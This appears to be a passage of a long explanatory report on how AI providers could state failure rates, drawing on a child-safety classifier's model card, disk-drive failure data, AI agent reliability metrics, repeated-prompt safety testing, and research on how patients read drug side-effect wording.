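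A deployer should therefore weight the group rates by the mix of groups on its own service instead of using the card's average. The exact weights are each group's share of the abusive images on the service, but nobody knows those shares in advance, so the make-up of the service's users is a rough substitute. It works better where people upload pictures of themselves and those around them than where they pass on images from elsewhere. The weighted rate is useful for estimating total misses, but the deployer still needs the separate rates to see which children it is failing to protect.

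A service that knows about the gap has a few imperfect options. It can lower the threshold for every image, which should raise detection in all groups but adds false alarms. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, suggest sending the kinds of images a classifier handles badly to human reviewers. Doing this for race would require a second system to guess the race of children in photographs, and that system would make errors too. A prominent button for users to report abuse, which OpenAI's guidance also recommends, is simpler and doesn't depend on the classifier's score.

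### The case for publishing

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that deployers need performance figures to decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human reviewers. Developers can also use the figures to see what to fix, and over time the figures could help the field agree on standard measures. Two of the five authors have a long-standing stake in the argument. Margaret Mitchell led the original model card proposal, and Camille François is ROOST's founding president.

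François and Mitchell had made a similar case in April with other colleagues. They wrote that, in their experience, organisations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they can't evaluate them. They gave no count, but the arithmetic above makes the claim plausible. A team that expects most flags to be right and finds that 99 in 100 are wrong may well conclude that the tool is broken.

Rodriguez and colleagues say fear of criticism and liability is a major obstacle to disclosure. They argue that hiding a risk doesn't remove it, and that without published figures nobody can tell whether one system is better than another. The fear is still reasonable, because critics can quote the 61.3% against OpenAI, just as competitors could quote Anthropic's injection rates. François and colleagues describe the result as a "tragedy of first movers", in which everyone waits for someone else to publish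 imperfect numbers first. They count fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM, so competition has done little to change this.

The competitors seem to have the same problem. Safe Online, which funds child-protection technology, reports that University of Bristol evaluators found that existing detection tools often do worse for victims from under-represented backgrounds, largely because the training data lack diversity.

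Another objection is that publishing a classifier's weaknesses helps offenders evade it. François and colleagues answer with a principle from computer security, that a system should have several layers of defence and not rely on secrecy. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a software company can often patch a published flaw within days, whereas fixing a classifier that is weak on one group may require new training data that most people can't legally possess. Still, keeping the weaknesses secret would leave deployers unaware that they need the other layers.

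Deployers still have nothing to compare the card's figures with. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause of the racial gap and show improvement, and they expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's police database, to perform differently. OpenAI itself calls for shared, independent benchmarks. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC keep a secure test set, run each developer's model on it and return the results by image type and group. Deployers could then compare recall between providers, though each deployer would still have to work out its own base rate.

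ROOST uses Coop to put some pressure on providers to disclose information about their tools. The software shows deployers a model card for every outside tool connected to it, with empty fields if the provider has disclosed nothing.

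## Reliability figures for disk drives and AI agents

A platform that adopts OpenAI's child-safety classifier has no other provider's figures to compare with those in the card. Buyers of disk drives can compare the makers' figures with public counts of how often drives failed at some large customers. In the best-known comparison, customers replaced drives about three times as often as the makers' figures implied, and those figures were also easy to misread.

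### A million hours

In 2007, makers of the best disk drives advertised a *mean time to failure* of 1 million to 1.5 million hours. A million hours is about 114 years. eWeek's *Hard Disk MTBF*, a trade article from that year, said this might puzzle readers, since disk drives had existed for only 50 years. The article is evidence that the figure was confusing, but it doesn't show how many buyers took it literally.

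Makers don't get the figure by waiting for drives to wear out. They run many drives for a short time, often in conditions harsh enough to make them fail sooner, or they use records from earlier products. From this they estimate the *annual failure rate*, the share of drives that fail in a year. They then divide the 8,760 hours in a year by that rate to get the mean time to failure. A buyer can reverse the last step:

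8,760 / 1,000,000 = 0.00876, or about 0.88% a year

For 1.5 million hours the answer is 0.58%.

Suppose a maker runs 1,000 drives for 1,000 hours each and one fails. One failure in a million drive-hours gives a mean time to failure of a million hours, although no drive ran for more than about six weeks. The test can't show how the drives will behave in their fifth year. The estimate is also imprecise, because a single failure is compatible with an annual failure rate as high as 4.2%. Readers can easily mistake "a million hours" for a drive's expected lifespan, which is like concluding that people live for 1,000 years because one 25-year-old in 1,000 dies each year.

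The annual rate is easier to use. A company with 200 drives and a rate of 0.88% should expect to replace one or two a year, and can buy spares accordingly.

### What customers counted

Schroeder and Gibson (2007), in *Disk failures in the real world*, compared manufacturers' figures with seven sets of customer records, which covered more than 100,000 drives from at least four manufacturers in supercomputing centres and internet companies. The datasheets implied that at most 0.88% of drives would fail each year, but customers replaced an average of 3.01%. Rates of 2–4% were common, and one group of drives reached 13.5%, even though the researchers had excluded drives past their nominal life of five years. A company with 200 drives would replace six a year at the average rate and 27 at the highest.

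Part of the gap arises because customers replace a drive when it fails their own test, which may be stricter than the maker's. One maker reported finding nothing wrong with 43% of the drives that customers returned. Even after Schroeder and Gibson reduced the replacement rates by 43%, most were still more than twice the datasheet rates. A drive can also pass the maker's test and still be too slow or unreliable for the customer's work.

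Makers' tests also assume a certain temperature, workload and standard of handling, which real machine rooms may not provide. And a single figure doesn't show how the failure rate changes with age. In one supercomputer that the researchers followed for five years, the replacement rate kept rising, and in the last two years it was 7 to 10 times what the datasheet implied. An industry association had proposed giving four figures for drives of different ages, but one of them covered months 13 to 60, so it would have hidden most of this rise.

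The failures also came in bursts. If they had been independent, the chance of 20 or more replacements in a month would have been less than 1 in 400, but nearly a fifth of the months had that many. Bursts matter because storage systems commonly keep spare copies of data on other drives, and they can lose data if a second drive fails before they have rebuilt the first. In this supercomputer, two drives were four times as likely to fail within an hour of each other as the usual formula predicts.

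One customer replaced all 11,000 drives in a file system after seeing too many write errors, and an investigation traced the errors to a lubricant breaking down. The maker eventually agreed that the drives didn't meet the warranty. The customer didn't record those replacements as failures, so the drives appear in the study with an annual rate of 3.3%.

### Backblaze's failure rates by model

Backblaze, a cloud storage company, has published failure rates for its own drives for more than 13 years. *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) reports 1,498 failures among 354,415 drives from April to June 2026. Together the drives ran for 31.6 million days, or about 86,400 years, so the annual failure rate was 1.73%. Backblaze (2026) reported a rate of 1.36% for all of 2025.

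The average is less useful to a buyer than the rates for each model, a few of which appear below.

| Drive model | Drives | Average age in months | Failures in the quarter | Annual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Digital 22 TB (WUH722222ALE6L4) | 45,665 | 19 | 63 | 0.55% |
| HGST 12 TB (HUH721212ALE600) | 2,599 | 78 | 7 | 1.08% |
| HGST 12 TB (HUH721212ALN604) | 9,694 | 84 | 180 | 7.63% |
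| Seagate 10 TB (ST10000NM0086) | 965 | 102 | 22 | 9.33% |
| Seagate 12 TB (ST12000NM000J) | 1,079 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Seagate 8 TB (ST8000NM000A) | 239 | 40 | 0 | 0% |

The two HGST drives have the same capacity and are nearly the same age, but one failed seven times as often as the other. Chance can't explain a difference that large, and a buyer who knew only HGST's average failure rate would miss it.

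Because Doyle gives the number of drive-days, readers can also calculate an upper bound on the failure rate of each model that had no failures. The 1,079 Seagate drives ran for a total of 268 years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1% a year. The model with 239 drives ran for a total of only 59 years, which gives a bound of 5.1%. A table of percentages alone would show that model tied for the best, even though it could be worse than the fleet average.

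Backblaze's definition of failure sometimes produces misleading figures too. Broadly, it counts a drive as failed if it stops reporting and hasn't returned by the end of the quarter, or if staff have logged a replacement. In the third quarter of 2025, a Toshiba 16 TB model had a failure rate of 16.95%. Backblaze explained that staff had pulled many of these drives to install new firmware (the drive's built-in software) and that nothing had broken. It expected the rate to return to normal. By the second quarter of 2026, the rate had fallen to 3.66%, still about twice the fleet's average.

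Toshiba supplied that firmware to improve the drives' performance and worked with Backblaze to install it. But this work caused the high published rate, so it can't have been a response to that rate. It is harder to tell whether the tables change what other companies buy, because they list drives, not purchases. Backblaze lets anyone download the full data if they accept sole responsibility for how they use it.

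### Why 90% can mean 43%

Tests of AI agents usually report an average success rate, but deployers also need to know whether the failures are spread across all tasks or confined to some of them. An agent that completes any task nine times in ten would score 90%, and so would one that always completes 90% of the tasks and never completes the rest.

A measure called pass^k distinguishes them. It is the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of k repeated runs. If the runs are independent, the first agent's score over eight runs is

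0.9^8 ≈ 43%

The other agent still scores 90%. It is also easier to manage, because a deployer can find out which tasks it fails and give those to a person. A similarly named measure, pass@k, counts a task as completed if *any* of the k runs succeeds. Over eight runs the first agent's pass@k is almost 100%, so a deployer who confuses the two measures will think that agent is much more reliable than it is.

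A pass^k figure for a small k can show that an agent fails often, but it is little help in judging how often rare failures happen. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 bookings has a pass^8 of 99.92%, which looks nearly perfect, but it would give the booking company 73 phantom appointments a year.

### The Princeton measures

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton credit pass^k to Yao and colleagues (2024) and propose a much fuller set of measures. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

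| Dimension | What it covers | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Low for all models; smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but rewording still tripped many of them |
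| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is right | Confidence now matches average success better, but doesn't always separate right answers from wrong ones |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the results are | The newest models broke far fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The researchers ran the agents five times on each task in two sets. One set has 165 tasks that test general research and file handling. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service, including changes to airline bookings. Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, and much less than accuracy did. It improved moderately in customer service and barely in the general tasks.

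Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that completes the same 60% of tasks every time and fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores 0.04. A high score therefore means that the agent's results are repeatable, not that it is good at the work.

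Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still average a good score, so they recommend treating safety as a separate requirement. They cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Their tests were far too small to check a rate that low. The customer-service results rest on 26 tasks run five times each, or 130 runs. Even if an agent had broken no rules in those runs, the upper bound on its violation rate would be 2.3% per run, and higher if violations clustered by task.

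Only 26 tasks remained because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50, including wrong answer keys. Some agents had lost marks for correct work, much as customers returned drives in which the maker found no fault. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy for every agent.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review that builds on the Princeton work, adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory. It also warns that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of tasks or judge. Deployers should therefore be wary of choosing a model because it leads by a point or two.

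### How the definition of failure changes the rate

Engineers often run electronics hotter or at a higher voltage than normal to expose weaknesses sooner. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts this idea to language models by asking them the same questions many times and varying the "temperature", a setting that controls how random their word choices are. Broadwater used 90 prompts covering 18 kinds of risk, such as fraud and weapons, and ran each prompt 100 times at the lowest temperature.

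Another model sorted the answers into categories. From these, Broadwater calculated failure rates for two small models under three definitions of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B, per 100,000 answers | GPT-OSS-20B, per 100,000 answers | Gemma's rate compared with GPT-OSS's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 times |
| Harmful answers, and failing to refuse clearly | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 times |
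| All of the above, and gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 times |

The answers are the same in every row. Gemma often avoided a harmful request without plainly refusing it, while GPT-OSS sometimes produced nonsense. The provider of GPT-OSS could truthfully report a rate of about 1.3% or 7.8%, depending on which definition it chose.

A deployer should choose the definition of failure that fits the harm it most needs to avoid. A company whose customers include children may want to count every unclear refusal. The booking company would care more about gibberish, which could drive away an ordinary customer. These tests don't show how often GPT-OSS produces gibberish in ordinary conversations, however.

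These rates depend most on the boundary between a safe answer and an unclear refusal, which an AI judge decided. Broadwater reviewed 100 judged answers by hand and recommends checking borderline cases more closely.

Before the long test, Broadwater ran a short one with three answers per prompt. Gemma and GPT-OSS scored almost the same, at 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. He concludes that short tests can hide large differences in reliability. Repetition does reveal prompts that fail only occasionally, but it can't explain the whole difference between the two tests, because extra runs should make an average more precise without pushing it up or down. Under the paper's scoring rules, Gemma's answers in the long test would earn about 0.88, and chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Something else probably differed between the tests, perhaps how the judge scored the answers.

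The comparison with electronics is also weaker than the method's name suggests. Raising the sampling temperature to 0.8 made little difference to the failure rates of three of the four models, and it lowered GPT-OSS's rate from about 8% to 3%. So a higher sampling temperature doesn't reliably bring failures on sooner in the way that heat can in a circuit. Most of the method's benefit comes from asking each question many times.

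### Could deployers pool their own counts?

Drive customers can pool their records because thousands of them own nearly identical units that stay in service for years, but Schroeder and Gibson warn that drives of the same model can differ if the maker changes a part, the firmware or the assembly line. Copies of an AI model are more alike than any two drives, but the products that deployers build on them differ. Some drives in Backblaze's tables are more than eight years old, whereas an AI model's failure rate may be out of date before a small company has collected enough conversations to measure it.

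AI failures accumulate much faster than drive failures. A popular model handles more conversations in a day than Backblaze has drives, so OpenAI could check its forecasts within weeks of a release. But providers hold most of those conversations, and customers have published little. Among the cases so far, the nearest equivalent to Backblaze's tables is a set of results from three companies that tried OpenAI's child-safety classifier, but each measured something different.

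Small deployers could pool their results if they agreed on what to count. Suppose 20 companies run similar booking assistants on the same version of a model, and each compares 1,500 confirmations with its calendar. If they find no phantom appointments in the combined 30,000 checks, the upper bound on the group's average rate is 1 in 10,000. One company's assistant could still be much worse than the average, so each would need to publish its own count as well as the total, along with the model version, the dates and the definition of a phantom appointment.

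## Side-effect rates on drug labels

If small companies pooled their counts of phantom appointments, they would still have to decide how to express the failure rate. "Rare", "0.01%" and "1 in 10,000" can all describe the same rate, but readers react to them differently. Most of what researchers know about this comes from medicine, where drug companies have to tell patients and doctors about rare harms.

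### Five words for five rates

In a 2009 guideline for drug companies, the European Commission defines five terms for how often a side effect occurs. The last column of the table shows how many of the booking company's 730,000 conversations a year each term would cover.

| Word | Official meaning | Failures a year for the booking company |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 73,000 or more |
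| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 7,300 to 73,000 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 730 to 7,300 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 73 to 730 |
| Very rare | Under 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 73 |

The guideline also covers side effects that doctors or patients have reported but nobody in the trials had. For these, the company should use the rule of three. If none of 3,600 people in the trials had the side effect, the upper bound on its rate is 1 in 1,200 and the right word is "rare".

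The same rule would label phantom appointments "common" after the owner's 300 clean tests, because the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100. She would need more than 30,000 clean tests to call them "very rare". The rule is cautious, but a reader who sees only the word "common" can't tell whether a company has seen many failures or has run few tests.

### How readers interpret the words

*Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002) reports four studies in which Berry, Knapp and Raynor tested the words on more than 750 people. In one of them, according to *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions*, 268 adults imagined taking a medicine for a throat or ear infection and judged all five words. The researchers concluded that the words led to "gross overestimation of risk" and that leaflets shouldn't use them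 yet.

People might read more carefully when the medicine is their own, so the same team recruited 120 patients at heart clinics in Leeds who were already taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry describe giving each patient a short statement that expressed the risk of one side effect as either a word or a number. The patients then estimated their own chance of having that side effect, and they could look back at the statement while they answered.

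| Side effect | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the number |
|---|---|---|
| Constipation ("common", or 2.5%) | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis ("rare", or 0.04%) | 18.0% | 2.1% |

Patients who read "rare" overestimate the risk by a factor of 450 on average. If the owner of the booking company read the word the same way, she would expect about 131,000 phantom appointments a year.

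The patients who saw numbers also overestimated the risk, by a factor of about 50 for pancreatitis. A few extreme answers may explain part of this, since each group had only 30 people and a single answer of 50% would raise the average by 1.7 points. The question also asked about the patient's own risk, so someone who understood "4 in 10,000" could still have thought that a heart patient was more likely than most to be one of the four.

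*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials, including this one. People gave higher estimates with words than with numbers at every level for which results could be pooled.

| Word | How much higher the estimate was with the word, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 31.5 | 19.8 to 43.3 |
| Common | 35.4 | 30.8 to 39.9 |
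| Uncommon | 11.2 | 5.7 to 16.7 |
| Rare | 10.1 | 4.6 to 15.6 |

Numbers also made people more willing to take the medicine, by 1.45 points on a six-point scale for very common side effects, 0.90 for common ones and 0.39 for rare ones. People who saw numbers were about half a point more satisfied with the information.

These results are consistent, but they come from a narrow set of trials. Two British groups ran all ten trials, nine used imaginary situations, and everyone answered straight after reading. Numbers also do not guarantee understanding. In the trials that reported accuracy, only 9% to 50% of the people who saw a number gave the correct probability.

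Different words would probably not solve the problem. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in which patients took "almost never" to mean 9.9% on average and "rarely" to mean 7.5%. If a provider says its model "almost never" invents a booking, some readers could expect it to happen in about one in ten conversations.

Patients also disagree with the official meanings when they go from numbers to words. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, researchers gave patients a frequency and asked which of the five words fitted it. For 1 in 200, 45% chose "common" and only 29% chose "uncommon", the official answer. So some people call a risk of 0.5% "common", while others who read "common" think of 34%. A provider can't fix this by changing the frequency range for each word, because people seem to use the words differently when they read them than when they choose them.

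Words such as "rare" are least useful for the low rates that matter here. In *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets*, a survey of 1,003 adults in England, 45% thought a "common" side effect was likely or very likely to happen to them. The share was 8.1% for "uncommon", 5.8% for "rare" and 4.1% for "very rare". Most readers reacted to the last three words in much the same way, even though they cover rates from nearly 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10,000. That difference could decide whether the owner pays for a calendar check.

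Printing the word beside the number doesn't help much either. In a trial of 339 people described by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, adding the word to the number raised estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug. A provider that has a number should therefore leave the word out.

### The same risk in four formats

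The format of the number also matters. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021), Freeman, Kerr and colleagues asked roughly 1,770 people in Britain to imagine being told their risk of dying if they caught the virus. Each person rated five risks, from 0.1% to 20%, on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk". One group saw percentages, and the others saw "x in 100", "x in 1000" or "1 in x".

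Risks seemed smallest as percentages at every level. For risks of 1% and above, ratings on the 100-point slider were about 10 points higher with "x in 100" than with percentages, 13 points higher with "x in 1000" and 30 points higher with "1 in x". The format made less difference at 0.1%, the risk closest to a tail failure rate. The researchers worried that people who saw 12% might move the slider 12% of the way along, so they gave another group an 11-point scale. Its ratings differed clearly only for the 20% risk.

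One likely cause is *denominator neglect*, the tendency to notice how many people are harmed and overlook the total. Readers think of 120 deaths when they see "120 in 1000" but only of the number 12 when they see "12%". A related error, *ratio bias*, is to treat 10 in 100 as a different risk from 1 in 10. But denominator neglect can't explain why "1 in x" seemed largest of all, since that format always shows just one person harmed.

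*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* advises against using "1 in x" for any purpose, because people find it harder to understand and it makes risks seem larger. The format also makes rates harder to compare. If one provider reports 1 failure in 8,000 conversations and another reports 1 in 12,000, the safer product has the larger number. The rates are easier to put in order when they are written as 12.5 and 8.3 per 100,000 conversations.

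According to the primer, people understand and remember a denominator of 100 more easily than one of 10,000. Knapp, Raynor and Berry had earlier tested official wording about blood clots and the contraceptive pill, which gave the risk as "x in 100,000", and fewer than one in eight women in higher education fully understood it. A percentage avoids the large denominator but puts zeros after the decimal point. No format makes 1 in 100,000 easy to read, so the best a provider can do is choose one denominator and use it throughout.

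### Feeling a risk without understanding it

The slider measured felt risk, not understanding, so these ratings don't show that "1 in x" works best.

In another experiment, Freeman and colleagues told participants that an 85-year-old man with a heart condition and diabetes had a 0.1% risk and that a healthy 30-year-old man had a 20% risk. Participants rated the older man's risk as higher. They could probably tell that 20 is more than 0.1, but their existing beliefs about age and illness outweighed the figures. Deployers may likewise discount a stated failure rate if they already think of a provider as careful or careless.

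The researchers tested understanding separately by asking people to give the risk as a percentage and as a number out of 10,000 while they could still see the information. People with better number skills were more likely to answer correctly and tended to feel less at risk. But people who saw the virus as a greater risk before the experiment were slightly more likely to give the correct number out of 10,000. How large a risk feels to someone therefore doesn't reliably show whether they have understood the figure.

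People also had more trouble reporting small risks. Their odds of giving the right percentage were more than three times as high for a risk of 2% or 20% as for one of 0.01%. People shown the survival rate did worse on both questions than people shown the death rate. A robustness score such as 97.13% is like a survival rate because it is the share of attacks that failed, so deployers may find it harder to understand than the share that succeeded.

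To balance people's feelings about a risk, Freeman and colleagues recommend giving it first as a percentage and then once as a number out of 10,000, because one format makes the risk feel smaller and the other makes it feel larger. The primer, which has a different aim, concludes that giving both adds no advantage. One clear number is enough for a deployer who will multiply the rate by its exposure.

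### Natural frequencies and icon arrays

Some researchers use "natural frequency" for any statement of the form "18 out of 100 women like you". The primer uses it only for problems with two linked events, such as having a disease and testing positive for it. In its example, 30 of 10,000 people have bowel cancer, and 15 of those 30 test positive. Of the other 9,970 people, 300 also test positive. So 15 of the 315 people who test positive, or 4.8%, have cancer.

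The usual alternative gives each step as a percentage and leaves the reader to combine them. The primer's own version lists the chance of having the cancer as ".003%", but 30 in 10,000 is 0.3%. Fourteen experts in risk communication printed a figure that was a hundred times too small, so a shop owner can certainly misread one.

The evidence for natural frequencies is strongest for problems of this kind. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, doctors often made mistakes with percentages but did far better with natural frequencies, and even children could solve such problems. A classifier's provider should therefore write "of 10,090 flagged images, 90 are abusive" instead of giving the base rate, recall and false-alarm rate and leaving the deployer to combine them.

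The case for natural frequencies is weaker for a single rate. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) favours them for showing what a treatment does. Two web experiments in *Perceived risk of medicine side effects* (Knapp, Gardner and colleagues) also suggest that some readers judge side effects more accurately with frequencies than with percentages. But half of the 14 people whom Freeman and colleagues asked about frequencies said they were hard to understand, and some said they had to convert them into percentages first. According to the primer, percentages work better for comparing two separate risks, as a deployer does when choosing between models.

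An *icon array* is a picture of, say, 100 small figures with some coloured in. It reduces denominator neglect because the reader can see the people who come to no harm. *Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that icon arrays help even people with very poor number skills. But they don't suit rare events. To show a rate of 1 in 10,000, a provider would need a grid of 100 by 100 figures with one coloured in. To show 1 in 100,000, it would need ten grids of that size with only one figure coloured in across all of them.

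A chart with a logarithmic scale, where each step is ten times the last, can show common and rare failures together. But when Freeman and colleagues discussed such a scale with 29 people, 21 found it confusing or thought it misrepresented the risks. In a later experiment with a 12% risk, people reported understanding the logarithmic scale about as well as an ordinary one, but the comparison didn't require anyone to read a very small risk from the chart.

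### The drug facts box

Patients can't decide whether to take a drug from its side-effect rates alone. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes a one-page table that gives the chance of each good and bad outcome with and without the drug. Its example is Abilify, which some people with depression take alongside an antidepressant. In trials, akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, affected 25% of people who took Abilify and 4% of those who took a placebo. An advertisement for the drug listed akathisia among milder problems such as headaches and gave no rate for it.

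With Gilbert Welch, they tested the box in two randomised trials, published in 2009. Participants saw advertisements for two drugs, either with or without the box. In one trial, the drugs treated heartburn, and one was clearly better. Asked which drug they would choose for bothersome heartburn, 68% of those who saw the box picked the better one, compared with 31% of those who did not. Woloshin later called this "a really dramatic improvement" on WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?*. The other trial used drugs for preventing heart disease, and participants who saw the box were better informed about the benefits.

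This is some of the best evidence that a disclosure can change a choice as well as a belief. But the choice was imaginary, and the disclosure was compared with an advertisement, which is a low standard. Schwartz and Woloshin also disclose that they founded a company, Informulary, and hold shares in it.

The facts box may have helped for reasons other than its brevity, since it also put two options side by side and showed what each one achieved. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,397 adults read either a four-page official medication guide or one of two single-page versions. The shorter versions improved comprehension but did not lead to better decisions.

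Still, a number helps only the readers who find it. In another study that Yang and colleagues review, readers of three leaflets that complied with EU rules found only 75% of the topics they looked for, but understood about 90% of what they found. An appendix is therefore a poor place for a provider's worst forecasting error.

A facts box for the booking assistant would need a column showing the error rate without it. The owner would want to know how many appointments her receptionist used to get wrong, which the provider can't tell her. Providers can give a narrower comparison, the failure rate with and without safeguards, as Anthropic does for prompt injection.

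### Warnings to people who choose for others

Doctors resemble deployers more closely than patients do, because they choose a product whose harms fall mostly on somebody else. They also depend on what the maker discloses. In the United States, drug companies write the labels and the FDA reviews and approves them. Schwartz and Woloshin found that labels can still omit important results. The label for Zometa, a cancer drug, warned that a dose of 8 mg could damage the kidneys but left out that in the trials 33% of patients on that dose had died, compared with 19% on the approved dose.

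Wording affects doctors' decisions despite their training. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well*, researchers asked general practitioners to imagine being a 55-year-old woman. Of 132 who read that a medicine would cut their risk of dying from heart disease within ten years by 50%, 68% said they would take it. Of 136 who read that it would raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, only 18% did. Both statements describe a fall in risk from 2% to 1%. The second gives the actual rates, and gives them for survival instead of death, so the study can't show which difference put the doctors off.

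The public responds to relative figures too. In *How Should the Impact of Different Presentations of Treatment Effects*, a pilot trial with 770 people, 86% said they would start taking statins when shown the relative reduction in risk, compared with 60% to 69% when shown one of five other formats. OpenAI also used a relative figure when it said a new model produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2.

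Warnings to doctors can cause harm when they express risk in relative terms. In 1995, letters to British doctors and media reports said that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. As Büchter and colleagues recount, the absolute increase was 0.014 percentage points, or about 1 woman in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed.

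Most warnings have much less effect. In 2012 Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of what happened after the FDA warned about a drug. Some warnings reduced prescribing quickly and sharply, but many had a delayed effect or none. Prescribing fell most when a warning concerned a single drug, although doctors sometimes switched to a similar one. Repeated warnings had more effect than single ones, but they worked slowly and affected new prescriptions more than existing ones. Advice to monitor patients more closely had little effect.

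Some warnings also affected patients they weren't meant for. After the FDA warned in 2003 and 2004 that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in children and teenagers, doctors prescribed fewer of them to adults as well. A 2024 review of the stronger studies by Stephen Soumerai and colleagues found that young people received less care for depression after the warnings, while drug poisonings and suicides rose. Studies that compare trends before and after a warning can't rule out every other cause, but these found no sign that the warnings achieved their purpose.

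If deployers respond to warnings as doctors do, OpenAI's advice against using Whisper in "high-risk domains" was the kind of warning least likely to work, because it named no product or task. A specific warning such as "Do not use this model to write medical notes unless you keep the recording" would have been harder to overlook. Warnings may also have more effect on companies that are still choosing a model than on those that have already built a product on one.

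### What AI providers could borrow

The Commission's rules for calculating rates are more useful to AI providers than its five frequency terms. Companies may not base a frequency on the number of problems people happen to report. Nabla's statement that hallucination had never been reported as a significant issue would not have met that standard. Companies must also group different names for the same problem, such as drowsiness and sedation, because counting them separately would make each look rarer. If two sources give different frequencies, the company should use the higher one unless the other is clearly more reliable. Companies also may not include general reassurances such as "well tolerated".

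The rates themselves are harder to copy for AI. A drug company tests a fixed product, so the tablet in the pharmacy has the same ingredients as the one in the trial, but AI models and the products that deployers build on them keep changing. Drug trials also often have a placebo group, which shows how many people would have had a symptom such as a headache without the drug. Finally, drug trials count harm per patient, while AI providers count it per reply, attempt, scenario or conversation.

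The experiments may not fully apply to deployers either. A patient wants to know whether a side effect will happen to her, and at 1 in 10,000 it almost certainly won't. At the same rate, the owner of the booking company has to plan for 73 failures a year. Patients tend to overestimate rare side effects, but a deployer who considers only whether a single case will fail could decide that 1 in 10,000 is nothing to worry about. The reviews by Büchter and by Yang cover patients and the public, so they don't show whether deployers overestimate or underestimate rare failures.

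Providers will also have failures with no known rate. For side effects like this, the Commission allows the phrase "not known". In *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side‐effects information* (2014), Tong, Raynor and colleagues showed a similar phrase, "likelihood unknown", to 18 people in Sydney, who strongly disliked it. One said that it showed "ignorance and non-testing", and others thought the company was protecting itself against lawsuits. The group was small, but its reaction suggests that a provider could lose trust by admitting to a gap that a competitor doesn't mention. If the provider has run some tests, it can report them instead: "no failures in 3,000 test bookings, so the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000".

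## Seat belts and floods: the same risk over a longer period

Patients who read that a side effect is "rare" tend to greatly overestimate how likely it is. With other hazards, though, many people treat a small enough chance as zero. Researchers have tried to correct this by stating the same risk over a longer period, such as a lifetime of driving or the term of a mortgage. This changes what people say they will do and what they choose in experiments, but it made no visible difference when researchers observed people in their cars.

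### When a small chance counts as none

*Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes a game in which people ran an imaginary farm and chose which hazards to insure against. Every policy cost $500, and every hazard had an expected loss of about $495. 73% of players insured against a 1-in-4 chance of losing $1,980, but only 33% insured against a 1-in-500 chance of losing $247,500, which would have cost them the farm. Under standard economic theory, more people should insure against the larger loss, because insurance is most useful against losses that people can't bear themselves.

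Slovic and colleagues suggest that people can worry about only so many things, so they ignore risks with a probability near zero. Companies may do the same. According to *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012), chemical firms had estimated the chance of an accident like the one at Bhopal, India, in 1984 to be so low that they ignored it. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) cites a study in which people making hypothetical business decisions rarely asked for probabilities.

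Other people react strongly to unlikely losses. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found that many people would pay nothing for insurance while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the probability vague, making it 1,000 times higher had almost no effect on what people would pay, and worry mattered much more. *Insurance decisions for low-probability losses* reports the reverse of the farm result, with people buying more insurance against the less likely losses when the expected loss stayed the same. A provider therefore can't assume that the owner of the booking company will ignore a rate of 1 in 10,000. She might panic instead, and the average reaction of many owners could be unlike either response.

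### One trip or 40,000

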